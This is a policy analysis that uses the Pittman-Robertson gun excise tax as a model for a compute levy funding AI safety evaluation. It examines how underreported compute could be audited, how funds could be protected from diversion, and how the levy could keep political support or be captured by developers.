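An earmarked levy can lose money at every stage. Developers can underreport their computing, the agency that runs the fund can spend too much of it on itself, and evaluators can use their share for other purposes. The gun tax has had problems of each kind. Congress's rules for recipients and the agency would suit AI fairly well, but checking the tax itself would be harder because computing operations don't have serial numbers as rifles do.

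### How the Treasury checks the gun tax

Gun makers and importers calculate their own tax and generally report it every quarter, according to NSSF's *Do I need to file my quarterly Firearm Ammunition Excise Tax return*. TTB, the Treasury bureau that collects the tax, uses a risk analysis to decide whom to audit. Its audit staff dates to 2001, when the government planned to check taxpayers owing more than $250,000 a year, according to TTB's *Tax Audit Division*. A rifle maker owes that much on about $2.3 million in taxable sales.

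At the gun industry's trade show, TTB (2020) described a full audit. Two or three auditors typically spend two weeks at the company, interviewing its accountants and testing individual transactions. They may ask for sales records, price lists, bank statements, income tax returns and the "bound book", the log in which a licensed gun business records the guns it acquires and disposes of. The log is a useful check on a maker's tax because it is kept for law enforcement. A company that left 1,000 rifles off its tax return would have to leave them out of the log too, and the police might discover this when they traced one.

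Most of the common errors on TTB's list are mundane, such as late returns, delivery deductions that don't match actual costs, and tax-free sales without documents to support them. Some are easy to make by accident. For example, a maker may not realize that it owes tax on a gun it lends to a writer.

Audits of companies that had miscalculated their tax led to large bills for additional tax, penalties and interest, according to TTB's *Notice to all Federal Firearms and Ammunition Excise Tax (FAET) Payers*. A company may not be able to blame its tax adviser for the mistake if the adviser's fee depended on the tax saved. Under the general rules for federal taxes, filing late costs 5% of the unpaid tax per month, up to 25%. A maker that owed $1 million and filed and paid three months late would owe another $150,000, plus interest.

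Federal law keeps tax returns confidential, so the public seldom learns which gun makers TTB has penalized unless a dispute reaches court. A compute levy should probably be more open. It would have only a handful of payers, and the government could publish each developer's total after a year's delay. Competitors know roughly how much computing a model requires and could point out a total that looked too low.

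### Checking a developer's compute

A low rate would give developers little reason to underreport their spending. A developer with $25 billion of taxable spending would owe $50 million at 0.2%, so hiding a fifth of that spending would save it $10 million, which is hardly worth risking a fraud investigation. At the gun tax's 10% rate, hiding the same share would save $500 million. The penalty should rise with the amount hidden, because a flat fine like New York's $1,000 a day would be too small to deter a developer in either case.

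People also report more honestly when someone else reports the same figure. The Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans fail to report about 1% of their wages, which employers report separately, but more than half of the income that nobody else reports. For a compute levy, the companies that sell developers chips, cloud services and electricity could file the separate reports.

Chip purchases show how much computing a developer could have done. In a year, 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips could perform about 7 × 10^27 operations at their rated speed, or 2.8 × 10^27 at the 40% of that speed assumed earlier. A developer that had those chips but reported a much lower total would need to explain the difference. But purchase records don't show how the developer used its chips, and they leave out chips that it rented or that an affiliate bought abroad.

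Cloud bills are better evidence, because they show which customer used which chips and for how long. A cloud company can often also tell what kind of work the chips were doing. A large training run keeps thousands of chips constantly exchanging data, while a model answering customers needs only a small group at a time. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to distinguish, because the model generates many attempts much as it generates answers for customers. Google also trains on its own machines, so it would be supplying the records used to tax it. Even outside suppliers aren't always neutral, since Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic.

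Electricity readings are hard to fake, but they give the least information about what the chips were doing. Suppose a busy B200, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws 2 kilowatts. The 31 million chip-hours needed for 10^26 operations would then use about 62 million kilowatt-hours. If a data center used ten times as much electricity in a year, its chips could have done about 10^27 operations. A developer that reported only 3 × 10^26 operations of training there would have to explain what the chips were doing the other 70% of the time.

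The developer might say that the remaining 7 × 10^26 operations went to serving customers, and auditors could compare this with its sales records. At 2 × 10^12 operations per token, as in the earlier example, that would be enough for 350 trillion tokens. Chips usually work less efficiently when answering customers than in training, so the auditors should accept a much lower number, perhaps half that. But if the developer's records showed only 20 trillion tokens, most of the computing probably went to something else.

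Internal use is the hardest excuse to check. Developers' staff and AI agents use their models heavily, and nobody outside the company bills for it, so auditors would need the developer's own job logs, which record what each group of chips was running. They could test a log by taking two saved copies of a model from different points in a training run and repeating the training between them. This would confirm that the logged training took place, but it wouldn't reveal training that the developer had left out of the log.

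The best remedy is probably to copy TTB's treatment of tax-free sales, which requires the maker to document the exemption. A levy could count all of a frontier developer's computing as training unless the developer documented another use. The developer, rather than the fund, would then lose money if its records were poor.

With these checks, auditors would have a good chance of catching a developer that hid half its training, but might well miss one that hid 5%. If every developer did this, a $100 million levy would lose $5 million, which is tolerable. The same underreporting would matter more if a safety rule used the reports to decide which models needed testing, because a developer just above the threshold could avoid testing.

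### The condition on hunters' license fees

The Act's strongest safeguard protects hunters' license fees, which the federal government never handles. Under the U.S. Code's *Pittman-Robertson Wildlife Restoration Act* (1937), a state cannot spend its share of the gun tax until its own laws prohibit "the diversion of license fees paid by hunters" to anything except running its fish and game department.

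Suppose a state receives $20 million a year from the gun tax and collects $40 million in license fees. If its legislature takes $5 million of the fees for schools, it risks losing $20 million, four times what it gained. So besides paying for conservation, the federal money protects twice as much state money.

The federal rules, in eCFR's *Administrative Requirements, Pittman-Robertson Wildlife Restoration and Dingell-Johnson Sport Fish Restoration Acts* (2026), define license revenue broadly enough to prevent most ways around the ban on diverting it. License revenue includes interest on the fees, land bought with them, and rent from that land. If a state's parks department took over a marsh that the wildlife agency had bought with license money, that could count as diversion even though no cash moved.

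Only the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service can declare a state in diversion, and the state loses its eligibility on the day the director signs the declaration. To regain it, the state must repay the diverted money with interest from a source other than license fees, and pass a stricter law if its existing one is inadequate. If the state diverted land, it must return the land to the wildlife agency in about the same condition, or provide other land with at least the same market value and benefit to wildlife. It can pay cash instead only if the director agrees that neither is practical. The state must also compensate the agency for the time it was without the land. Federal money already committed to a project stays available during the diversion.

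Similarly, a state that misuses the federal money itself must replace it before sharing in any later distribution. The Act also limits what a state can charge for central services outside its wildlife agency, such as a statewide payroll office, to 3% of its annual share.

But the Act doesn't protect money from general taxes, which leaves a large gap. A legislature could give its wildlife agency $10 million from general taxes one year and nothing the next without diverting any license fees. Federal rules address this only in the unusual case where a state pays for some hunters' licenses and wants those hunters to count in the formula that divides the gun tax. The state must then keep its discretionary funding for the agency at or above the average of the previous five years.

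### What auditors have found in the states

The law provides for an audit of each state every five years, and the Interior Department's inspector general now conducts these audits. An early round recovered more money than it cost. In *Fish and Wildlife Service*, Hill (1999) of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told lawmakers that the Service had spent about $4.4 million on audits since fiscal 1996. Completed audits of 21 states had recovered about $5.4 million, and another $9.6 million was still unresolved.

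An Iowa case involved a much larger sum, though perhaps no loss to wildlife. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service grants awarded to the State of Iowa* (2024) covers the two years to June 2021. It reports a potential diversion of $16,788,874 in license revenue, because another state agency might have gained control of the money to invest it.

Iowa was later one of twelve states that asked the federal government to clarify that such investments are allowed. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service agreed in *Administrative Requirements, Pittman-Robertson Wildlife Restoration and Dingell-Johnson Sport Fish Restoration Acts* (2026). Since March 2026, depositing or investing surplus license money with the state treasurer has not counted as diversion. The change is sensible because a wildlife agency gains nothing from leaving money idle, but it also shows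 that recipients can help rewrite the rules auditors apply to them.

In a 2024 audit of New York, the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General questioned $9,943,832 in costs related to in-kind contributions and found a potential diversion. States can count in-kind contributions, such as volunteer labor, toward their quarter of a project's cost. If a state overvalues them, the federal government pays more than its share.

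An audit does not necessarily stop an agency from mishandling money again. In December 2000, the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General reported that West Virginia had diverted license revenue to law enforcement and administrative expenses. A later audit by the same office, *Wildlife and Sport Fish Restoration Grants*, found that the same agency had not ensured proper use of its grants and license revenue. The auditors questioned $2,516,416 and made 11 recommendations.

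These figures don't show how much money the states misused. Auditors question a cost when they doubt that the state was entitled to charge it, and the state may later produce better records. A potential diversion doesn't affect a state's eligibility unless the Service's director declares an actual diversion.

In Illinois, an apparently large problem turned out to be mainly bad bookkeeping. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Wildlife and Sport Fish Restoration Grants Awarded to the State of Illinois* (2026) examined four reimbursement requests totaling $3,891,199 and found that the state could not show that allowable spending supported them when it made them. The state took nearly five months to provide the records, which did support the costs. Staff had been estimating labor costs since the state removed its old accounting system, and an employee who left in 2023 had directed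 invoices to an electronic inbox that nobody else knew about. Illinois mostly hurt itself, since it had spent $7.6 million more on the four grants than it had recorded and could have claimed more federal money.

Proper accounts can also hide a failure to serve the program's purpose. KAXE's *Federal audit says concern over DNR logging on wildlife habitat are valid* (2025) reports that auditors found Minnesota had used its grants appropriately. But wildlife staff told the auditors they felt pressure to meet timber-cutting targets regardless of the effect on habitat. The Service had previously withheld grant money over this dispute. Similarly, an AI evaluator could have every invoice in order while its staff are under pressure to go easy on a developer.

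### How the Fish and Wildlife Service spent its own share

Until 2000, the Fish and Wildlife Service could use up to 8% of the gun tax for administration, a limit that the ammunition maker Charles Horn had negotiated in 1937. In fiscal 1998 it used $13.5 million of about $180 million, plus $17.4 million from the related fisheries program. Hill told Congress that weak controls had produced "a culture of permissive spending".

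Records in the regional offices and at headquarters differed by about $105 million. Administrative errors explained $85 million of that, but in July 1999 officials still couldn't account for the other $20 million. The Service had also paid the Census Bureau for a survey long before the money was needed, losing more than $400,000 in interest. One region charged the programs almost $50,000 of its director's salary for a year, although the director oversaw many other programs. The head of the office that ran the programs had his own subordinates approve his travel expenses.

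The Service's director also had a discretionary fund, which gave out about $3.8 million in grants. Applicants had to provide little more than a title, a purpose and an estimated cost. The fund supported three projects, worth $280,000, that the regular grant program had rejected. If the head of an AI evaluation fund could award grants this way, people close to a developer could easily bypass peer review.

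GAO had found similar problems in the fisheries program in 1993, and the Service had promised to fix them. In *Fish and Wildlife Service*, Hill (2000) was therefore "hopeful but not confident" that the Service's latest promises would produce lasting change. Clark (2000), the Service's director, accepted many of GAO's concerns in *Administration of the Federal Aid Program* but said charges from other organizations were often unfounded.

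Hill gave Congress three options: allow the Service more time, restrict its spending by law, or make it seek administrative money from the general budget each year so that all of the tax went to the recipients. Congress chose to restrict spending. The bill in the House Committee on Resources' *Wildlife and Sport Fish Restoration Programs Improvement Act of 2000* (2000) would have limited administrative spending to $5 million a year for each program at first. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Wildlife and Sport Fish Restoration Programs Improvement Act of 2000* (2000), the White House objected to a limit below 4%. The final law was more generous than the House bill, allowing $8.2 million for each program in fiscal 2003.

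The law lists what the Service can spend administrative money on, mainly staff time devoted to the program, related overheads and audits. The Service can spend no more than $25,000 a year on anything else, and only after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Any administrative money it doesn't commit in time goes to the states. Every two years, accountants with no other connection to the Interior Department audit what the Service spent.

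The restrictions seem to have worked. GAO's *Fish and Wildlife Service* (2006) found that the Service spent about $8.6 million administering each program in fiscal 2005, roughly half as much as before, and had resolved the old discrepancies in its records. The first outside audit, which covered fiscal 2001 and 2002, found no major weaknesses. However, it did not appear until 2005, and by mid-2006 the accountants had not audited any later years. The audits have continued, and the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Independent auditor's biennial report* (2023) covers fiscal 2021 and 2022.

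A compute levy could copy the list of permitted expenses and the outside audits, but it would need a looser limit on total administrative spending. The wildlife program's limit has risen with consumer prices from a base of about $12.8 million in fiscal 2022 and is now roughly 2% of the fund. The same percentage of a $100 million levy would pay for only four people at the $500,000 each assumed earlier. Assigning two full-time auditors to each of five developers would take ten people and cost $5 million, not counting staff to review grants. A limit near the original 8% would be more realistic.

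The fund should also have more than one watchdog. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Interior Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others. The office has continued to audit state wildlife agencies, but the dismissals might make an inspector general more cautious about investigating an AI fund. GAO, which reports to Congress, could also audit the fund.

### What diversion would mean for AI safety money

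Diversion would be harder to define for AI safety than for wildlife. The clearest case is using safety money to make models more capable. Suppose a laboratory gets a grant to study why AI agents lose track of long tasks. It could describe this as reliability research, but a fix would make the agents more useful to their developers and possibly more dangerous. Some projects do serve both purposes. A grant council could ask whether a developer would pay for the work anyway to improve its products, and decline to fund it if so. Accountants can't judge this from invoices, so the auditors would need technical experts to read a sample of the research.

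General overheads are easier to measure. Universities commonly add 50% or more to a project's direct costs to pay for buildings and administration. If overheads were charged at 50% on all the work funded by the $45 million for new tests and research chips, they would take $15 million and leave $30 million for research. Pittman-Robertson's 3% limit covers only services outside the wildlife agency. Applied to all of a university's overheads, it would be too strict, and many universities would turn down the money. At 15% of direct costs, overheads would take about $6 million.

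Levy money can replace existing money inside an organization, just as it can in a government's budget. A university might close a $2 million safety program, reopen it with a levy grant, and spend its own $2 million on a new sports center.

### A draft condition for recipients

A condition modeled on the one from 1937 could read roughly as follows:

1. An organization may receive levy money only if its other money for AI safety is legally reserved for that work.
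2. Its spending on AI safety from other sources must each year at least equal its average over the previous five years, adjusted for inflation.
3. Overheads may add no more than 15% to the direct cost of a project.
4. An organization that breaks these rules receives no new levy money until it has made up the shortfall, with interest, from funds not already reserved for safety. Contracts already signed continue.

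The first rule would protect donations a university had accepted for safety research, just as the Act protects license fees. But the university could avoid the rule by asking donors for unrestricted gifts. A wildlife agency can't avoid it as easily, because under the federal rules nearly everything hunters pay the state for the right to hunt counts as license revenue.

The second rule, for maintenance of effort, would close the gap that the 1937 Act left for general taxes. However, a five-year average would let an organization cut its spending after a period of growth. If it had spent $6 million, $8 million, $10 million, $12 million and $14 million in successive years, its average would be $10 million, so it could cut $4 million without breaking the rule. Using the previous year's spending would prevent this but would discourage temporary increases. A recipient could also keep its total up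 by reclassifying ordinary computer science as safety research, or apply through a new center with no spending history. The rule should therefore apply to the whole university or company group, and auditors should use the same definition of safety work every year.

The limit on overheads would tempt universities to charge administrators' salaries directly to projects. Auditors can look for this by comparing projects, since one with two managers for every researcher would stand out.

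Congress would be the hardest body to bind. The 1937 condition works because the federal government can withhold money from a state whose legislature breaks it. If Congress cut the $10 million it gives CAISI, no higher body could withhold money from Congress, and stopping CAISI's levy money would punish the evaluators for Congress's decision. The law could instead send CAISI's levy share to the grant council until Congress restored the $10 million. Testing would continue, and CAISI's supporters in Congress would have a reason to oppose the cut. A later Congress could still repeal the rule, but it would have to do so openly.

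The government can't punish developers that cut their own safety budgets by withholding grants, because developers pay the levy and don't receive grants. Congress could instead charge them for the reduction. If a developer cut its payments to outside testers from $20 million to $5 million, it would owe an extra $15 million. But a competitor that had never paid for outside testing would owe nothing extra, so the rule would penalize the company that had done more. Developers that expected such a law would also have a reason to cut their safety spending before it passed. Requiring every developer to publish what it pays outside testers, and letting the levy provide the minimum funding, would be fairer.

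## Keeping political support and the original purpose

The gun tax has lasted since 1937 largely because gun makers, hunters and shooters defend it. Congress has helped keep their support by letting states spend some of the money on target ranges and recruiting hunters and shooters. Developers who paid a compute levy might ask for similar favors but would probably be less willing to defend the levy in return.

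### How the purpose widened

When Congress moved the handgun tax into the wildlife fund in 1970, wildlife agencies gained a large new source of income without anyone paying a new tax. Handguns brought in about a third of the receipts in fiscal 2025. The amendment set aside half of the handgun revenue for a second purpose, hunter safety and outdoor target ranges, but states could spend that half on wildlife instead, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Tax on Bows and Arrows* (1972).

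In 1972 Congress added an 11% tax on bows and arrows, to start in 1974. The congressional committee behind the bill thought bowhunters should pay "a proportionate share" of the cost of the wildlife areas they used, as gun hunters already did. To avoid taxing toys, the bill covered only bows with a draw weight of at least 10 pounds and arrows at least 18 inches long. The bill also let states build indoor ranges. The committee expected the tax to raise about $2 million a year, but Archery Business, a trade magazine, puts the industry's average contribution over a recent decade at $57 million a year.

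The purpose changed further in 2019, when Congress allowed states to spend money on recruiting hunters and recreational shooters and set aside $5 million a year for national recruitment campaigns. The archery industry had wanted this for years. According to Inside Archery, another trade magazine, the Archery Trade Association urged its members to lobby for the change so that agencies could use the industry's tax money to train new archers and bowhunters. The National Wildlife Federation (2019) also supported the bill because it expected more hunters to bring in more money for conservation.

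| Amendment | Who gained | Effect on the coalition | Effect on the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handgun tax and hunter education, 1970 | Wildlife agencies, handgun owners and people learning to hunt | Gave handgun makers and owners a reason to support the fund | Added safety training and outdoor ranges |
| Archery tax, 1972 | Wildlife agencies and target archers | Brought in the archery industry | Small, mainly by adding indoor ranges |
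| Recruitment, 2019 | Gun and archery companies, and agencies that sell hunting licenses | Pleased the industry but angered some conservationists | Large, since a tax on guns can now pay to promote shooting |

### Whether recruiting hunters helps wildlife

Wildlife for All's *The R3 Effect* argues that states are taking money from wildlife to promote shooting. (R3 stands for recruiting, retaining and reactivating hunters.) The group wants state agencies to serve hunters less and the wider public more. It cites Wisconsin, which offered $600,000 to build or improve shooting ranges and favored sites near large populations. Congress allowed this use of the money, so it isn't diversion in the legal sense.

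The group also examined more than 1,800 state projects from fiscal 2022. About 73% of the money went to restoring and managing wildlife. Another 17.3% went to recruitment, temporary ranges and intermediate hunter education, 5.3% to permanent ranges and beginners' courses, and 3.7% to other support for shooting sports, such as youth camps and marksmanship contests. Wildlife for All believes the share spent on recruitment is growing, but figures for a single year can't show that. Some of the spending it objects to also pays for hunter education, which states have been able to fund since 1970.

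Defenders of recruitment reply that new hunters and shooters buy taxed equipment, which brings in more money for wildlife. According to the Congressional Research Service, they also argue that hunters support conservation because they want healthy game populations.

The financial argument is plausible, but it depends on how many people the programs recruit. Hunters' purchases produced roughly $212 million of tax in fiscal 2020, or about $18 for each of the 11.5 million people who hunted in 2016. To bring in $5 million of extra gun tax, the national campaigns would have to recruit about 270,000 additional hunters who hunted for one year, or 27,000 who hunted for ten years. License fees and any new target shooters would reduce the number needed.

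There is some evidence that the programs attract people who already hunt. Wildlife for All cites a 2022 Wildlife Management Institute study in which many people at recruitment events had bought a license the year before. Keeping existing hunters is one of the programs' aims, so these events weren't necessarily a waste, but agencies can't count revenue from people who would have hunted anyway as new.

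### How agencies came to depend on gun sales

Wildlife agencies now get most of their gun tax money from people who aren't buying for hunting, so they gain when Americans buy guns for any reason, including fear of crime. In EHN's *Guns, money, and power*, John Casellas Connors, who studies conservation funding at Texas A&M University, asks whether it is right to pay for conservation with gun sales driven by fear and conflict. Ron Regan, who directed the states' Association of Fish and Wildlife Agencies, replied that it was "a broad leap" to treat the money as dirty.

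*The Eco-Munitionary Subject* (Casellas Connors, Carlino and Rea, 2023) examines how the link between guns and conservation has survived the decline of hunting. It traces the amendments to the Act since 1937 and analyzes the language on the websites of gun, hunting, shooting and conservation groups. It argues that the Act helped to create a new kind of environmentalist, the "eco-munitionary subject", and has in turn changed to suit this person. Roughly, this is someone who sees buying guns and ammunition as a way of looking after nature.

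The study's method is suited to examining how groups describe themselves. It can't show whether the money changed an official's decision, because organizations use their websites to present what they want the public to think.

Lead ammunition is a better test of the agencies' independence. Hunters' lead bullets leave fragments in the animals they hit, which can poison eagles that eat the remains. In 2017 the Interior Secretary, Ryan Zinke, lifted a ban on lead ammunition in national wildlife refuges, and the states' association joined the gun industry in supporting him. A wildlife professional who spoke to EHN anonymously said that the agencies "have decided it's all about money". Regan said the association was partly defending due process, because the previous administration had imposed the ban at the last minute and disregarded the states' role in managing wildlife.

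Regan's explanation could be true, since states often resent federal orders even when guns aren't involved. California also banned lead ammunition for all hunting in 2019 and still receives gun tax money. The law sets each state's share by formula, so the gun industry can't cut it to punish a ban. The lead dispute gives some reason to suspect that the money influences agencies, but it falls well short of proof.

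Agencies have come to promote shooting. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service praises the tax for bringing new people into target shooting, a sport that more than 47 million Americans practiced with guns in 2022. Through a program called Partner with a Payer, gun company employees go on field trips with wildlife biologists, and state officials tour gun factories.

### Evidence that wildlife recovered

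Some animal populations have recovered strongly since the 1930s. The Wildlife Society's *The Pittman-Robertson Act* (2022), a fact sheet supported by hunting and conservation groups, says that white-tailed deer increased from fewer than 500,000 to nearly 30 million and wild turkeys from about 30,000 to 7 million. The early figures are rough because few states counted their wildlife carefully then, but both species are clearly far more common now.

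The tax's contribution to this recovery is harder to estimate, because states also restricted hunting and forests grew back on abandoned farms. Deer increased from 500,000 to 30 million over 85 years, or only about 5% a year. A healthy herd with enough food and little hunting can grow several times as fast, so legal protection alone might have produced much of the recovery.

The case for the tax is stronger for turkeys. Ohio had no wild turkeys left to protect in 1931, so unless birds wandered in from neighboring states, somebody had to bring them back. State agencies trapped wild turkeys where they were still common and released them elsewhere, which took staff, vehicles and years of trial and error. The gun tax helped pay for this work, though states might have found some of the money from other sources.

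Every state could join the program from the start, so a before-and-after comparison can't settle the question. The formula's minimum and maximum shares might help, since they give some states much more or less money than their area and number of hunters alone would. Researchers could compare how wildlife fared in those states and in similar states that the limits didn't affect.

Both success stories involve animals that people hunt. Hunters could see more deer from one season to the next, which helped convince them the tax was worth keeping. If AI evaluators prevented a disaster, most people would never know.

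### Attempts to repeal the tax

The people who pay the gun tax have defended it even when politicians wanted to end it. The National Rifle Association (NRA) wrote in 2001 that hunters had insisted on keeping the tax when an earlier bill would have repealed it, though the NRA did not date the bill.

In June 2022 Representative Andrew Clyde of Georgia introduced another repeal bill, the RETURN Act. He argued that the government shouldn't tax a constitutional right. MeatEater's *Congressman Introduces Bill Repealing Pittman-Robertson* reports that Clyde, who owned a gun store, had 53 cosponsors, but that support for his bill among gun makers was "essentially nil".

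Clyde proposed to replace the tax with up to $800 million a year from energy and mineral leases. The gun and ammunition tax raised $1.214 billion in fiscal 2021 but almost exactly $800 million in fiscal 2025, according to Congressional Research Service figures. One conservation group pointed out that lease income can also fall sharply.

The NRA and the gun industry's trade association both opposed the bill, according to Outdoor Life's *This Bill Would Repeal Excise Taxes on Guns and Ammo*. A month before Clyde introduced it, they were among 43 groups that signed a letter defending the tax. The groups warned that if the money came from elsewhere, hunters and shooters might lose "the seat held at the decision-making table". So gun groups value the tax partly because it gives them the influence that Casellas Connors objects to.

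The National Wildlife Federation (2022) also denounced the bill, so both gun groups and conservationists opposed Clyde. Five Republican cosponsors soon withdrew. One, Glenn Grothman of Wisconsin, said he had changed his mind after looking at the bill more closely, according to Audacy's *Bill to repeal a tax on firearms and ammunition loses steam*. Congress never passed the bill.

Gun taxes without such a coalition have fared worse. The $200 federal tax on silencers went to the general fund, and Congress recently cut it to zero. *Cornyn Supports Bill to Prohibit State Excise Taxes on Firearms* (2026), from Senator John Cornyn's office, praises that cut and announces his support for a bill to ban state gun taxes such as California's AB 28. That bill, the *Freedom from Unfair Gun Taxes Act of 2025*, expressly leaves the Pittman-Robertson Act unchanged.

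Unlike the wildlife tax, the silencer tax was meant to discourage sales, so earmarking may not be the only reason Congress treated the two differently. The industry also does not defend every part of the wildlife tax. The House has passed a bill to exempt devices that fire less-than-lethal projectiles, which would cost the fund some revenue without threatening the rest.

### Trying the model on other activities

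Congress extended the gun tax model to fishing in 1950, when it dedicated a tax on fishing tackle to restoring fish. In 1984 it added money from taxes on fuel for motorboats and small engines. The Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation's *Fueling Conservation* (2026) puts the fishing fund's income at more than $790 million in fiscal 2025, almost as much as the gun tax raised.

Unlike the wildlife fund, the fishing fund needs renewal every five years, according to the Association of Fish & Wildlife Agencies' *The Association Commends the Distribution of Funding* (2026). Its latest authorization ran to September 30, 2026. Two senators introduced a renewal bill that spring, and in May a House committee included a five-year renewal in its highway bill, according to the Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation's *Sport Fish Restoration Advances with the Highway Bill* (2026). But Congress didn't finish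 the highway bill before the authorization expired.

Instead, Congress passed a stopgap. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, extends the fishing fund's spending authority through December 11. The Senate passed the stopgap 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and Kimble (2026) reports that President Trump signed it on September 2. The fund avoided a lapse, but its supporters gained only ten more weeks. On November 30, Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) reported that lawmakers still needed a deal by December 11 to avoid a government shutdown.

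Being part of a larger bill helped the fishing fund this time, because hardly anyone wanted to block highway money, but it also has risks. The same stopgap cut federal transit money by 20% by leaving out guaranteed advance funding for public transit, according to *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026), an update from APTA, the transit industry's association.

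Renewal also gives payers a regular opportunity to ask for tax cuts. One item in the House Natural Resources Committee's *Proposed Changes for Next Reauthorization of Sport Fish Restoration and Boating Trust Fund* would reduce the tax on bait buckets with built-in aerators from 10% to 3%. The manufacturers have a reasonable complaint, since a customer who buys the bucket and aerator separately pays no tax. But AI developers could ask for much larger cuts each time a compute levy came up for renewal.

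#### Backpacks and birdwatchers

In the 1990s state wildlife agencies campaigned for a similar tax on outdoor gear such as backpacks and binoculars, so that hikers and birdwatchers would also help pay for wildlife conservation. Manufacturers objected, and Congress never enacted it. Tim Richardson, a longtime conservationist, told EHN that makers of backpacks, cameras and binoculars were still opposing such taxes in 2000 and "wouldn't contribute a dime".

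Gun makers were already paying their tax in 1937, but the backpack makers would have had to accept a new one, as AI developers would under a compute levy.

Supporters of broader wildlife funding then sought general revenue through the Recovering America's Wildlife Act, which would have put up to $1.3 billion a year into the wildlife fund's neglected second account. More than 1,000 groups backed it, and the House passed it in June 2022 by 231 votes to 190. The full Senate never voted on it, partly because of its cost, officially estimated at about $14 billion in added deficits by 2032. By mid-2026 Congress still hadn't enacted it.

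This is discouraging for supporters of AI testing, because developers would oppose a tax on them and general funding would have to compete with other spending. But the $100 million evaluation budget is less than a tenth of what the wildlife bill would have cost each year.

### Whether evaluators would favor more compute

A levy with a fixed rate would give evaluators the same kind of financial interest in AI training that wildlife agencies have in gun sales. The conflict would be more serious for evaluators because they may have to recommend that a developer stop a training run, whereas wildlife biologists don't decide whether a rifle is safe to sell.

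Setting the budget first and adjusting the rate to match would remove most of this incentive. Congress should also not tie the budget directly to the number of models tested, since that would again reward evaluators when developers trained more models.

The conflict would return if developers stopped training altogether. The $200 million reserve would pay evaluators for two years, but those who recommended a longer pause would risk their own jobs. Congress could add a standby charge on revenue from existing models, payable only when the levy and the reserve couldn't cover the budget. People would still use those models, and evaluators would still need to test them.

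A fixed budget gives evaluators a different reason to distort their results, since making models sound more dangerous than they are could win them a bigger budget next year. Part of the grant money could pay other teams to try to replicate the most alarming and most reassuring results. Neither replication nor any choice of tax base would help with evaluators who hope to work for a developer later, and that hope is probably a stronger temptation than a slightly larger public budget.

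### How developers could capture or repeal the levy

Thousands of companies pay the gun tax, but under the estimates for 2026, OpenAI alone would pay half of a $100 million AI levy. Repeal would save the company $50 million a year, so a $5 million lobbying campaign that raised the chance of repeal by ten percentage points would recover its cost in expected savings within a year. If the testing prevented $100 million of expected harm a year, repeal would cost the average American about 30 cents a year, too little to make most people call their senator.

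The AI industry already spends on this scale. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Developers might not need to get the levy repealed if they could change how the money was spent. The closest equivalent to recruiting hunters would be teaching people to use AI. Congress could describe such courses as safety education. Some would help people avoid scams and mistakes, but they would also bring developers new customers. Cheap computing power for startups would be another popular request. A law that defined the levy's purpose as testing models and improving the tests would make both uses harder to add without an open vote.

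One restriction in the wildlife law would be especially harmful if Congress copied it for AI. Wildlife for All objects to the law's ban on groups using the money to "promote or encourage opposition to regulated hunting or trapping". A similar rule for AI might forbid evaluators from using levy money to oppose the lawful development of AI. An evaluator could then break the rule by reporting that a model is too dangerous to release.

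#### What developers have said about paying

Some AI executives have supported much larger taxes than this levy. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that large companies give 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, to a fund for American citizens. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025 that the government might take about 3% of what AI companies earn from their models and redistribute it. A company with $20 billion in model revenue would then pay $600 million a year. By comparison, a 0.2% levy on Anthropic's estimated research and training compute for 2026 would be about $28 million.

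Both men were talking about sharing AI's wealth, not paying people to find faults in their products. Their companies have supported outside testing mainly through voluntary arrangements. In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. Anthropic has also invited METR's evaluators into its offices and promised proposals on how governments could fund such work. This support doesn't amount to accepting a compulsory levy, but it would make it awkward for the companies to argue that outside testing isn't worth paying for.

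### Who would defend the levy

The levy's obvious defenders are the people it would pay, but there would be few of them. The example budget would pay for about 130 people to work on testing and research, and most senators would have no AI evaluator in their state. The gun tax, by contrast, funds wildlife agencies in every state and has the support of millions of hunters.

Spreading grants among universities in many states would give more members of Congress a reason to protect the levy. The $40 million for developing new tests could support 20 university teams at $2 million each. But good researchers aren't spread evenly across the country, and guaranteeing every state a grant would turn a research program into a way of rewarding districts. A council could instead help teams at less well-known universities apply, while still judging every proposal on its merits.

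Businesses that use AI might be more influential allies. A hospital chain or an insurer has a financial reason to want reliable test results and already has lobbyists. It would also bear little of the levy's cost at first. Evaluators could earn its support by publishing results that buyers can use, such as how often a model leaks confidential records, as long as this didn't displace research on rarer and worse dangers.

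Safety campaigners would supply most of the early enthusiasm for a levy. They could help pass it without a financial interest, just as garden clubs and women's groups helped pass the 1937 Act although they paid little of the tax. Defending a levy for decades is harder than passing it, because campaigners move on to other causes while developers pay every year.

Some developers might defend the levy too, because a company that already pays outside testers would prefer its competitors to share the cost. The levy could also give developers some influence, as the gun tax does for shooters, but Congress should be reluctant to seek their support that way. Congress could let them comment publicly on the budget and on how the agency calculates the rate, without giving them a seat on the body that chooses evaluators.

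### Sunset clauses, reviews and a fixed budget

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It appeals to people who worry that a levy will outlive its usefulness. That worry is reasonable for AI, since a tax on training compute could be badly out of date in five years.

A sunset would help the levy's opponents more than its supporters. Repealing a permanent levy takes votes in both houses and usually the president's signature, while a levy with a sunset ends if Congress fails to act, and 41 senators can block an ordinary renewal bill. Supporters might renew the levy by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, but only if they controlled both houses and could fit it into the reconciliation bill. When the fishing fund reached its deadline in 2026, Congress renewed it as part of a bill that almost everyone wanted. Supporters of a levy on a few rich companies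 might not have a similarly popular bill to attach it to.

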